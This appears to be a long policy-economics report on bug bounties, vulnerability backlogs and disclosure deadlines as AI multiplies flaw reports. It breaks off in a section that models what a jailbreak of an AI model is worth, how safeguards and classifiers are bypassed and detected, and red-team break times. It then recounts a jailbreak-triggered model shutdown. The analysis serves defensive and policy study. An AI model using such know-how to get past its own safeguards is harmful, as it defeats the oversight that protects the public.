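The first proposition depends on researchers searching harder when bounties are higher. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses more than 3,800 monthly observations of programs on the bounty platform HackerOne from 2014 to 2020. A 10% higher bounty brought only 1% to 2% more valid reports at the median, and Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation.

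They also think this is probably an underestimate, because they could not account for how severe the flaws were. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners hardly respond to price but the best researchers do.

Newer evidence from Google supports the managers. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the reports from before and after the increase. It measures elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found for each 1% change in the average reward paid.

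| Flaws reported to Google | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| In reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| High or critical severity | – | – | 0.26 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| All | – | – | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |

The overall figure is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the response for the most sensitive products was over 30 times larger. That estimate is based on about six flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after, so its interval is wide. Google also launched a separate program for its cloud products that October, which may have drawn some of the extra reports.

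Higher bounties hardly changed the number of new researchers, but a few of the newcomers were very productive, and existing researchers moved to the better-paid targets.

The race model fits Google's data better than it fits the older HackerOne study. At the example values of Oyama and colleagues, a 10% higher bounty attracts about 25% more researchers, and researchers win about 17% more races. The resulting elasticity of 1.7 is roughly ten times the HackerOne estimate but close to Google's 2.16 for reports of exceptional quality. Google's figure is the better comparison because the model covers only experts looking for severe flaws. However, the response for severe flaws as a group was much weaker, which counts against this comparison.

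Both studies support the claim that higher bounties bring more valuable reports, but neither could observe attackers, and nobody has shown that attackers then find fewer flaws. The closest evidence comes from Sridhar and Ng's data, in which financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, when the median program received four. Flaws in banking are easier to turn into money, so some finders may use or sell them instead of reporting them, but banks may also have fewer flaws.

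### What happened when researchers flooded in

The pandemic provided an early test of a sudden rise in the supply of researchers. Many people lost work or were sent home in the spring of 2020, and some started looking for flaws through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. Zrahia, Gandal, Markovich and Riordan summarize what followed in an article for the economics research network CEPR.

Valid reports rose sharply, but most of the increase was duplicates, which earn nothing. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from 36–37% in 2019 and 2021 to 16%. That drop alone cut the average payment per valid report by 55%. The number of bounty programs grew only slightly. The four economists calculate that companies would have paid for more than twice as many distinct flaws if demand had kept up with supply.

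This episode fits the prediction that reports can multiply without a matching rise in protection. But the pandemic brought in more people without, unlike AI, reducing the effort each search took. A researcher whose chance of payment fell by half still spent the same number of hours. With AI, duplicates also take less effort to produce, so low average payments may not drive researchers away as they would have in 2020.

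Recruiting new researchers can also uncover more flaws than getting extra effort from existing ones. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 public programs on HackerOne, models each researcher's chance of finding another flaw as a fixed fraction of the chance of finding the last one. If that fraction were 80%, a researcher who was certain to find one flaw would have a 51% chance of finding a fourth after finding three. Under this model, if a barrier to entry left a program with one researcher searching three times as hard instead of three researchers, the program would find fewer flaws for the same total effort.

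The case for barriers is that open programs attract many more invalid reports. Sridhar and Ng report that public programs on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many researchers as invitation-only ones but receive about ten times as many invalid reports. *Bug Bounty Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) describes the same trade-off between quantity and quality. Most companies had chosen private programs before AI-generated reports became common. According to CEPR, more than 90% of new programs on Bugcrowd were private.

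### Does it matter who pays?

A bounty program pays researchers for finding flaws and reports them to the one company that can fix them. Other buyers may have different incentives. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) studies a company that buys flaws and sells subscribers protection against them, as the security firm iDefense did at the time. It compares that company with a coordinator like CERT, which receives reports from volunteers, arranges a fix with the software's maker and then warns everyone.

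As in the race model, paying for flaws makes researchers search harder and attackers, who have less to gain, search less. But an unregulated company has a reason to leak flaws once its own subscribers are safe. Suppose an attack would cost a customer $10,000. A subscription that prevents the attack is worth $500 if the attack has a 5% chance of happening, and $3,000 if leaks raise that chance to 30%. Kannan and Telang find that this incentive almost always makes the unregulated market worse for society than the unpaid coordinator.

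Banning leaks helps, but the company still protects only its paying customers. A coordinator that pays no rewards still does better than the company if volunteers are likely enough to find the flaw anyway. A publicly funded coordinator that pays researchers and warns everyone does better than the market in every case.

The model includes only one buyer and one flaw, and it leaves out the cost of checking reports. But if AI makes volunteers more likely to find flaws for free, the case for paying a private intermediary gets weaker. The coordinator would then need its money more for people to check the volunteers' reports than for rewards.

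## Why some bounty programs closed and others paid more

A report protects nobody until someone checks it and fixes the flaw. Checking means finding out whether the flaw is real, whether anyone has already reported it, and how much harm it could do. Fixing means writing, testing and releasing a patch, then getting users to install it. In *The pressure*, Daniel Stenberg describes this work at curl, a free data-transfer program that he has led for almost 30 years and that runs in phones, cars and televisions. For each real flaw, the curl team has to verify the claim, judge the flaw's importance, write a patch, work out when the mistake entered the code, write a public advisory and keep the finder informed.

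AI has multiplied vulnerability reports without adding people to check them and fix the flaws. Filters help with junk reports, which waste reviewers' time. But valid reports can still overwhelm a project, because someone has to fix each flaw.

### Two floods at curl

curl started paying for reports in April 2019. By the time it stopped, on January 31, 2026, finders had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, explains that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025.

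The awards cost curl nothing because a donation-funded pool called the Internet Bug Bounty paid them, but the team was short of time. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that a report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in 20 is real, the team spends 30 to 240 hours checking reports for every real flaw. At $100 an hour, even the low end comes to $3,000, more than twice the average award.

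Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each report but decided against it. International payments and refunds would have created more work, and a fee would have kept out some people with real findings.

Reports fell at first after curl stopped paying bounties. In March, they rose past their old level and became much better. By April, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025 and confirming 15% to 16% of them (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The share of real reports had at least tripled, so the team had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Stenberg expected close to 50 vulnerabilities for the whole year, but the team had already confirmed 81 by November, as he reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

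It is unclear how much of the improvement came from ending the bounty. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, so better AI models probably explain much of it. Bounties also do not always attract junk reports. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly in the year curl's rose sharply.

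Valid reports proved harder to stop. curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, recalls that the maintainers felt relieved within days. Companies that rely on curl could have bought support contracts to keep a channel open during the break, but none did, and Stenberg concludes that they were not worried. Their lack of concern is weak evidence that the break was safe, because a company might not notice an attacker secretly using a flaw. The October 14 release fixed 22 flaws, one of high severity.

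### Closures and entry rules elsewhere

The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, stopped taking new reports on March 27, 2026. The program had paid for flaws in widely used free software since 2013. Under its most recent rules, the finder received 80% of each award and the project that fixed the flaw received 20%. HackerOne (2026) attributes the pause to a shift in the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them.

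The fund is the clearest case of a program closing because people were finding too many real flaws. It paid only for flaws that a project had already confirmed, fixed and announced, so junk reports could hardly have been its own problem. More valid claims would also have used up its donations faster, although HackerOne does not give that as a reason.

The pause also ended the bounty at Node.js, which makes software for running JavaScript on servers and had relied on the fund since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project did not make the decision itself. Node.js was already struggling with poor reports, receiving over 30 between December 15 and January 15, more than its team could handle, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The project began to require a minimum score based on a reporter's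 past reports. In February it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from newcomers with no score, who now have to contact the team on a chat service first.

In March, Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes this as a more than fourfold rise in submissions, but a queue can grow much faster than submissions do. If a platform can check 100 reports a day and has 500 waiting, a rise in submissions from 100 to 180 a day would bring the queue to 2,180 after three weeks. That is a 336% increase in the queue from an 80% increase in submissions.

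Bugcrowd linked many of the accounts behind its flood of reports to security firms that seemed to want training data rather than bounties. The firms appeared to be sending weak reports from multiple false identities to train AI systems on Bugcrowd's verdicts, which were free but would be expensive to buy from experts. Cutting bounties would not deter these firms, so Bugcrowd bans such accounts permanently. It also requires identity checks after ten invalid reports, and can suspend an account for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row if they came from unchecked AI output. A later rule limits how many reports Bugcrowd will hold at once from an account with a poor record.

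Other platforms charge for access or limit it. Oyama and colleagues list several that handle flaws in cryptocurrency software. Cantina takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam, but refunds it if an honest report turns out to be wrong. Immunefi allows new researchers one report a day until one of their reports earns money. Since July 2023, well before the flood, Sherlock has withheld payment from researchers with too few valid reports.

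The code-hosting company GitHub kept its program open but raised its standards in May 2026. In *Raising the bar*, it asks for a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve. Reports that lead to a minor improvement without showing a significant risk now earn branded merchandise instead of cash.

Google went further: since October 1, 2026, its open-source bounty program has not accepted reports of flaws in the free software it publishes, such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. The company has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, it points researchers to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects, such as repairs.

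### Programs that raised their rewards

Google's bounty programs paid out more in 2025 than in any earlier year, over $17 million according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. In spring 2026, the company cut many individual awards for flaws in Android and Chrome and raised the top ones. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that the largest award, up to $1.5 million, is for a zero-click exploit chain that takes over the security chip in a Pixel phone and persists on the device. A chain that does not persist earns up to $750,000. The new rules favor flaws that automated tools have trouble finding.

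Google still expects to pay out more in total in 2026, according to its announcement, quoted in Paganini's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. If most awards shrink while the total grows, Google must be planning to buy more flaws, unless a few very large awards make up the difference. Buying more flaws at lower prices would fit the cheaper-supply argument for common flaws. According to SecurityWeek, a full exploit chain against Chrome still earns up to $250,000, with a bonus of the same size for bypassing one of the browser's main memory protections.

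OpenAI increased its rewards for flaws in its software in November 2026. The highest basic award is still $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses, but Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also multiplies the award for a high-quality report, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers develop a fix.

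### Who closes and who pays more?

A report is worth less to a team that is already too busy to fix everything. Its value, before any bounty, is roughly:

> value of a report = q × (D − D₀) − c

q is the chance that the report describes a real flaw nobody has reported before, and c is the cost of checking it. D is the damage that fixing the flaw prevents. D₀ is the damage the team could have prevented by spending the same time on another flaw, so it is zero for a team with time to spare. The table uses invented amounts and sets c at $300.

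| Report | q | D | D₀ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable junk, team has spare time | 2% | $10,000 | $0 | −$100 |
| Minor flaw, team has spare time | 15% | $10,000 | $0 | $1,200 |
| Minor flaw, team is fully occupied | 15% | $10,000 | $10,000 | −$300 |
| Severe flaw, team is fully occupied | 15% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $13,200 |

Proof requirements, deposits and reputation scores are meant to raise the share of reports that are valid, which helps a program receiving junk. They do little for a team with a long backlog of similar real flaws, because another minor report only changes which flaws the team fixes. Such a team can add engineers, or stop paying for minor flaws and keep paying for severe ones.

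Differences in the capacity to check reports and fix flaws explain most of these outcomes. curl and the Internet Bug Bounty depended on small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, who could not hire more people when reports multiplied. Google and GitHub cut what they pay for minor findings but still reward serious ones. OpenAI's engineers use its own models to reproduce flaws and test fixes, which makes checking faster and leaves more time for repairs. That may be why OpenAI could also afford to raise its awards for medium flaws.

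A company's wealth alone is a poor predictor of whether it will close a program or pay more, since Google froze one program in the same year that it raised awards in others. The frozen program burdened open-source maintainers as well as Google's own engineers. Most of the reports it received were junk, and a rich company has no more reason than a poor one to pay experts to read them if its own tools can find the same flaws.

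Requiring proof may soon do less to limit the number of reports. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that producing a demonstration used to be a hard part of a finder's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Demonstrations still make reports easier to check, because maintainers can run them.

### Flaws that makers know about and do not fix

Sistany, who warns that makers are stockpiling known flaws, proposes to measure what share they fix before a product ships:

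> release coverage = confirmed flaws fixed before release ÷ confirmed flaws

Suppose a company confirms 200 flaws in a product and fixes 120 before release. Its coverage is 60%, and it ships 80 known flaws. The next year, AI helps it confirm 1,000 flaws and fix 240. It has fixed twice as many, but its coverage is 24% and it ships 760 known flaws.

The product is probably safer in the second year, because most of those 760 flaws would have been there anyway, undiscovered. Low coverage can therefore mean a company has looked hard, and a company can raise its coverage by looking less. To address this, Sistany recommends that companies publish the figure with a description of what they scanned and how. A workaround that leaves the flaw in place does not count as a fix. No maker publishes such a figure yet, so nobody knows what typical coverage is.

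Sistany also argues that the flaws left over are worse than average:

1. Teams weigh the cost of each fix against the flaw's estimated severity, so cheap fixes tend to come first.
2. A fix is expensive when it changes the basic design of a product or affects many of its parts.
3. Flaws of that kind are often valuable to attackers, because everything built on the faulty design inherits the weakness.
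4. The unfixed flaws are therefore more valuable to attackers than a random sample of all the flaws found.

In an invented example, a company finds 80 shallow flaws worth $1,000 each to an attacker and 20 design flaws worth $10,000 each, for a total of $280,000. If it fixes 60 of the shallow ones, it has covered 60% of the flaws but removed only 21% of their value.

The argument is weakest where it links the cost of a fix to the value of the flaw. Sistany acknowledges a clear exception, since a memory error in code that reads files from strangers is usually cheap to fix and very valuable to attackers. Teams also consider severity, so they may fix the most dangerous flaws first even when that is expensive. curl's record fits this objection better than it fits the argument. When a researcher at Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw on September 15, the team confirmed it within hours and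 brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent a batch of problems, none of which the team rated above low severity, and 11 of them were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. But curl is one unusually careful project, and nobody has tested the argument on a large company's list of postponed repairs.

A decision to leave a flaw unfixed can also go out of date. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, evaluators may accept a known flaw if exploiting it would take more time and expertise than the attackers they expect would have. AI reduces the time and expertise needed. Sistany points out that evaluators revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

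### Fixes that users do not install

The best data on fixing flaws come from a later stage, when organizations have to install an existing fix. Verizon studied flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organizations fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier, according to figures Sistany cites from Verizon's 2026 report. The share they left untouched rose from 12% to 16%, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

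The security firm Qualys, a partner in the study, found that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days among closed cases. But the total number of cases rose 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. If Verizon's percentages apply to those cases, the number organizations fixed rose from about 112 million to 137 million, while the number they did not fully fix more than doubled, from about 183 million to 390 million.

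The 2025 figures show that organizations were already falling behind before models such as Mythos Preview and the sharpest rise in AI discovery.

In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws, but allowed them to leave the least urgent until the next major upgrade of the affected system. CISA ranks flaws partly by whether the system is reachable from the internet and whether attackers are already using the flaw. Sistany accepts that agencies have to set priorities, but worries that these criteria date from a time when outsiders rarely found deep flaws. The criteria are also public, so attackers can work out where unfixed flaws are likely to remain.

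### Why buy a zero-day when an old flaw still works?

A known flaw that a victim has not fixed gives an attacker much the same access as a zero-day, at a much lower price. In a hypothetical example, a criminal could attack 1,000 companies and make $1,000 from each. If 62% have not installed the fix for a known flaw, an exploit for it brings in $620,000, and a zero-day that works on all 1,000 adds only $380,000. If 74% have not installed it, the zero-day adds $260,000, or 32% less.

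These percentages are the shares of flaws that Verizon did not count as fully fixed in 2024 and 2025. A partly fixed flaw may no longer be exploitable everywhere, so the real drop could be smaller. The calculation also applies only to attackers who don't care whom they attack. Slow fixing elsewhere gives a government no reason to pay less for a way into one fully updated phone.

Slow fixing also makes reporting a flaw less useful. In Rescorla's test, if public and secret attacks would do equal damage, reporting is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 50%. If slower installation of fixes increases the public damage by half, that threshold rises to 60%. Cheaper discovery also raises the chance of rediscovery, so the case for reporting gets stronger only if that chance rises faster than the threshold.

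How long the maker takes to fix a flaw matters just as much. Suppose other people find the same flaw once a year on average. If the maker takes three months to fix it after the report, there is a 78% chance that nobody else finds it before the fix. If the report waits in a queue for a year, the chance is 37%. A bounty that brings in more reports without more repairs can therefore improve safety very little.

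### Pressure on the 90-day deadline

Finders commonly give a maker 90 days to release a fix before they publish the details. The deadline pressures the maker, and the delay keeps the details from attackers, on the assumption that they are unlikely to find the flaw themselves in the meantime. The table shows the risk that somebody else finds it, calculated with the earlier rediscovery formula.

| Rate at which others find the flaw | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
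|---|---|---|
| 0.145 a year (RAND's average life) | 1% | 4% |
| 1 a year | 8% | 22% |
| 4 a year | 28% | 63% |
| 17 a year (the PHP flaw below) | 76% | 99% |

The last row comes from the PHP flaw that three parties reported in the fall of 2026. The second and third reports came within six weeks of the first, which implies a rate of about 17 a year. This is a rough estimate from a single flaw that drew attention because so many people found it, so most flaws will have much lower rates. The attackers who tried to exploit it before the secrecy period ended could have found it themselves or heard about it from someone who knew, and each extra finder adds to the number of people who know.

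The PHP case suggests that duplicate reports are useful, even though bounty programs normally pay nothing for them. A second report is evidence that the flaw is unlikely to stay secret, so the maker could bring the fix forward and might pay a small sum for such reports.

Shorter deadlines help only if makers can meet them. At the Zero Day Initiative, the median flaw already takes longer than 90 days to fix. If finders published after 30 days, many flaws would become public before a fix was available, and attackers would no longer have to find them.

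curl has given up secrecy for its less serious flaws. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked finders to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only more serious ones in private. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that outsiders can then help judge the reports and check the fixes. Over the past few years, the team could quickly place more than 90% of reports below high severity, so the change affects most of what it receives. Stenberg admits that it gives attackers a slightly longer time to use these flaws, and says the project saw no way to avoid that.

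If others would soon have found many of the same flaws, the change gives up less secrecy than it would have a few years ago. Announcing a fix now also draws attention. Stenberg describes "an army of AI-using researchers" who feed each new set of fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes. Attackers can do the same, and according to Verizon, the typical organization takes about six weeks to fully fix a known flaw.

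### Could automated checking and repair catch up?

The shortage may be temporary, because AI can also check reports and write fixes. There is some evidence for this at curl, where the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities recovered within months and many reports now include a demonstration that a maintainer can run. Proposed changes to curl's code have caused much less trouble than security reports did, because about 200 automated checks test them before anyone has to review them.

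Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* argues for automating the early steps of reviewing reports. AI can sort reports, remove duplicates and send the promising ones to people, and experts need not spend time on reports that can't be reproduced automatically. Bugcrowd sells this kind of service. The company compares the problem to email spam, where filters eventually made email usable again, but adds that this took about a decade and that a convincing false report is harder to recognize than spam.

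Automated repair has improved as well. Sistany cites research systems whose patches pass the available tests for more than 80% of flaws in standard collections. Somebody has already located those flaws and learned to trigger them, and such flaws are the easiest to repair. A patch can also pass the tests without correctly fixing the flaw, as the Internet Governance Project's experiment with 630 patches showed.

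curl's experience with Anthropic's scanning service shows both how useful these tools are and how much work remains. On November 5, the service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing. One report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the very flaw it warned about. Some of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix.

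Sistany mainly objects that writing the patch is seldom the slow part. Teams also have to work out what else a change might break, adapt it to older versions, schedule a release and wait for customers to upgrade. Eliminating the work of writing patches would let a team fix only 25% more flaws if that work takes 20% of the total effort, but five times as many as before if it takes 80%. Nobody has published a breakdown that would settle this, and Sistany accepts that the argument fails if writing patches turns out to be most of the work.

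The other tasks may also be easier to automate than the objection implies. A model could do or speed up the work of finding when a bug entered the code, drafting an advisory and adapting a fix to older versions, and Sistany names the last as a promising subject for research. Makers have the least control over installation. A browser that updates itself can receive a fix within days, while a hospital or power company may have to test every change before restarting a machine.

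## What a jailbreak is worth, and to whom

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its safeguards should block. It is a very different good from a software exploit, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. This avoids the slowest part of fixing a software flaw, which is waiting for users to install the patch. The most valuable jailbreaks are universal ones, which unblock a whole class of harmful requests instead of a single request.

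### What a misuser gains

An exploit gets its holder into a machine that would otherwise stay closed. A jailbreak gets its holder work or advice from a model, and another model may offer much the same without one. The value of a jailbreak to a misuser is therefore roughly:

> value = (G − G₀) × N

G is what the misuser gains from one use of the jailbroken model. G₀ is what the misuser would gain from the best model that anyone can freely use for the same purpose. The difference, G − G₀, is the jailbreak's capability gain. N is the number of uses before the developer blocks the technique.

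In an invented example, a gang that breaks into small companies makes $500 per attempt with a jailbroken model and $400 with an open-weight one. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after 50 attempts, the gang has taken in $25,000, but the jailbreak is worth only $5,000 to it, because it adds $100 per attempt. If a better open-weight model lets the gang make $480 per attempt, the same jailbreak is worth $1,000.

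Open-weight models limit the price of a jailbreak because they hardly need jailbreaking. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and users can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer also cannot patch copies that other people are running.

The cap also limits how long a jailbreak stays valuable, with its value highest just after a closed model pulls ahead of open-weight ones. AISI estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure. If those gaps persist, a jailbreak for a new model's hacking skills should lose most of its value within about eight months, even if the developer never notices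 it.

### Every use may give the technique away

Each use of a jailbreak on a closed model raises the chance that the developer will find and block it, because the jailbreak passes through the developer's servers and the developer can search its records for signs of misuse. A software maker usually can't watch an attacker use an exploit on a victim's machine.

Suppose other people expose the technique at a rate of h₀ a month, and each use has a chance d of leading the developer to it. Someone who uses it m times a month keeps it for 1/(h₀ + d × m) months on average, so the expected number of uses is:

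> N = m / (h₀ + d × m)

If h₀ is 0.5 and d is 1%, a misuser gets about 17 uses at a pace of 10 a month, 67 at 100 a month and 95 at 1,000 a month. N never exceeds 1/d, or 100, at any pace. If two buyers each use the jailbreak 1,000 times a month, they get about 49 uses apiece, so the second sale cuts the first buyer's uses almost in half.

This limit doesn't protect against someone who needs only one answer. If one correct set of instructions is enough to build a weapon, N can be 1 and the jailbreak's value depends entirely on the capability gain.

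A jailbreak can stay useful after one developer blocks it if it also works on another developer's model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) discusses universal jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. A misuser blocked by one developer can move to another unless the developers warn each other.

Some techniques also still work on newer models. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws, tests each new model against its catalog of known jailbreaks. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on the company's next flagship, Fable 5. 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it had finished testing, so the last figure is a minimum. Developers can train safeguards against techniques they have already seen, so the decline is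 better evidence about old jailbreaks than about how hard it is to find a new one.

Blocking a jailbreak technique is much easier than removing the weakness it exploits. A programmer can fix a memory error by correcting the line of code that causes it, but a model's behavior comes from its training data. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this makes flaws harder to pin down. Developers therefore often add a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and answers. The classifier doesn't remove the model's abilities, and a differently worded request may still get past it.

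Developers disagree with outside researchers about how much work a fix takes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods block a whole class of them after a few examples. Google says that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Both can be true if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are describing known techniques and Google is describing the weakness that produces new ones.

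### How long it takes to find one

AISI's red team, which attacks models to test their safeguards, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. It measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. The table draws on AISI's report, a talk by the team's leader (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*) and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

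| What the team attacked | Expert time |
|---|---|
| A leading model's safeguards on biology | 10 minutes |
| Another leading model's, released six months later | over 7 hours |
| One model's safeguards on biology | about 5 hours |
| The same model's safeguards on other harmful topics | about 10 minutes |
| The newest ChatGPT's safeguards on hacking, spring 2026 | about 6 hours |

Seven hours of expert time cost $700 to $1,750 at the rate of $100 to $250 an hour used earlier, about 4% of the labor cost of RAND's median exploit. That cost sets a second cap on the price of a jailbreak, because a buyer with the right skills won't pay much more than it would cost to find another.

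Most buyers don't have those skills. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, and someone trying to misuse the model also risks losing their account in the process. The times include only the work of getting the model to comply, not whatever work remains before anyone can do harm.

Better models do not automatically have better safeguards. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, which also explains why biology is much better defended than other topics.

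Automation could make jailbreaks cheaper to find, as it has for software flaws. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If combining public techniques is enough, other people will soon find the same combinations. That would raise h₀ in the formula above, reducing the value of each jailbreak as it becomes cheaper to find.

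### Who would pay for a jailbreak?

Governments are the main customers for expensive exploits, but they probably have less use for jailbreaks. A government on good terms with a developer can ask for a model with fewer safeguards, and other governments can run an open-weight model on their own machines. The remaining buyers are criminals, terrorist groups and states that want a closed model's extra ability but cannot get approved access.

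Some terrorists and criminals already use jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can design explosives and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that criminals have bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude.

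In these cases people used jailbreaks, but none involves a known purchase. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher with no well-paid way to report a jailbreak might sell it on a black market, but that is a prediction. The evidence for underground sales of jailbreaks is much weaker than the evidence for exploit sales, which includes payments recorded in leaked contracts and court cases.

The formulas also predict a small market. Experts can find a jailbreak in hours, and it loses value with each use. Sellers must compete with the many finders who publish their jailbreaks for free on the social network X. A sale would make most sense soon after the release of a much stronger model, to a buyer who needs only a few answers.

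Prompt injection, a related flaw, should be easier to sell than a jailbreak. It lets an attacker take control of someone else's AI agent through instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The attacker wants the victim's data or money, which an open-weight model can't provide, so the price depends on the victim, as it does for a software exploit. OpenAI has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection, according to The Decoder.

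### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026, two of the world's strongest AI models were taken offline because of a jailbreak that may have been worth nothing to someone trying to misuse them. Anthropic had released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9, both built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to anyone and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

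Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Because of this "safety margin", a request just over the blocking threshold is still unlikely to be dangerous, and people can get past the safeguards without reaching anything the company is worried about.

A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

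A private report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much larger consequences. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

- On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called government officials about the report. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.
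- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details.
- At about 5:30 p.m., the White House sent a letter imposing export controls.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

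The order required a license before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

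The two sides disagree about whether the order was avoidable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow. Nolan also relays a report that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak. Anthropic says the White House never raised this with the company. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, cites later reporting that traced the suspicion to a different incident weeks earlier.

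Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. In the value formula, G − G₀ was zero for everything in Amazon's report.

Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. A jailbreak can cost the model's developer far more than anyone would pay to misuse it.

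### Had the safeguards failed?

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and believes she was the only outside expert to have done so. She told The Atlantic, as Willison (2026) quotes, that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by the company she runs, she argues that Amazon had not found a jailbreak at all:

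1. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for ordinary repairs. They then did several steps by hand to produce scripts that test the repairs.
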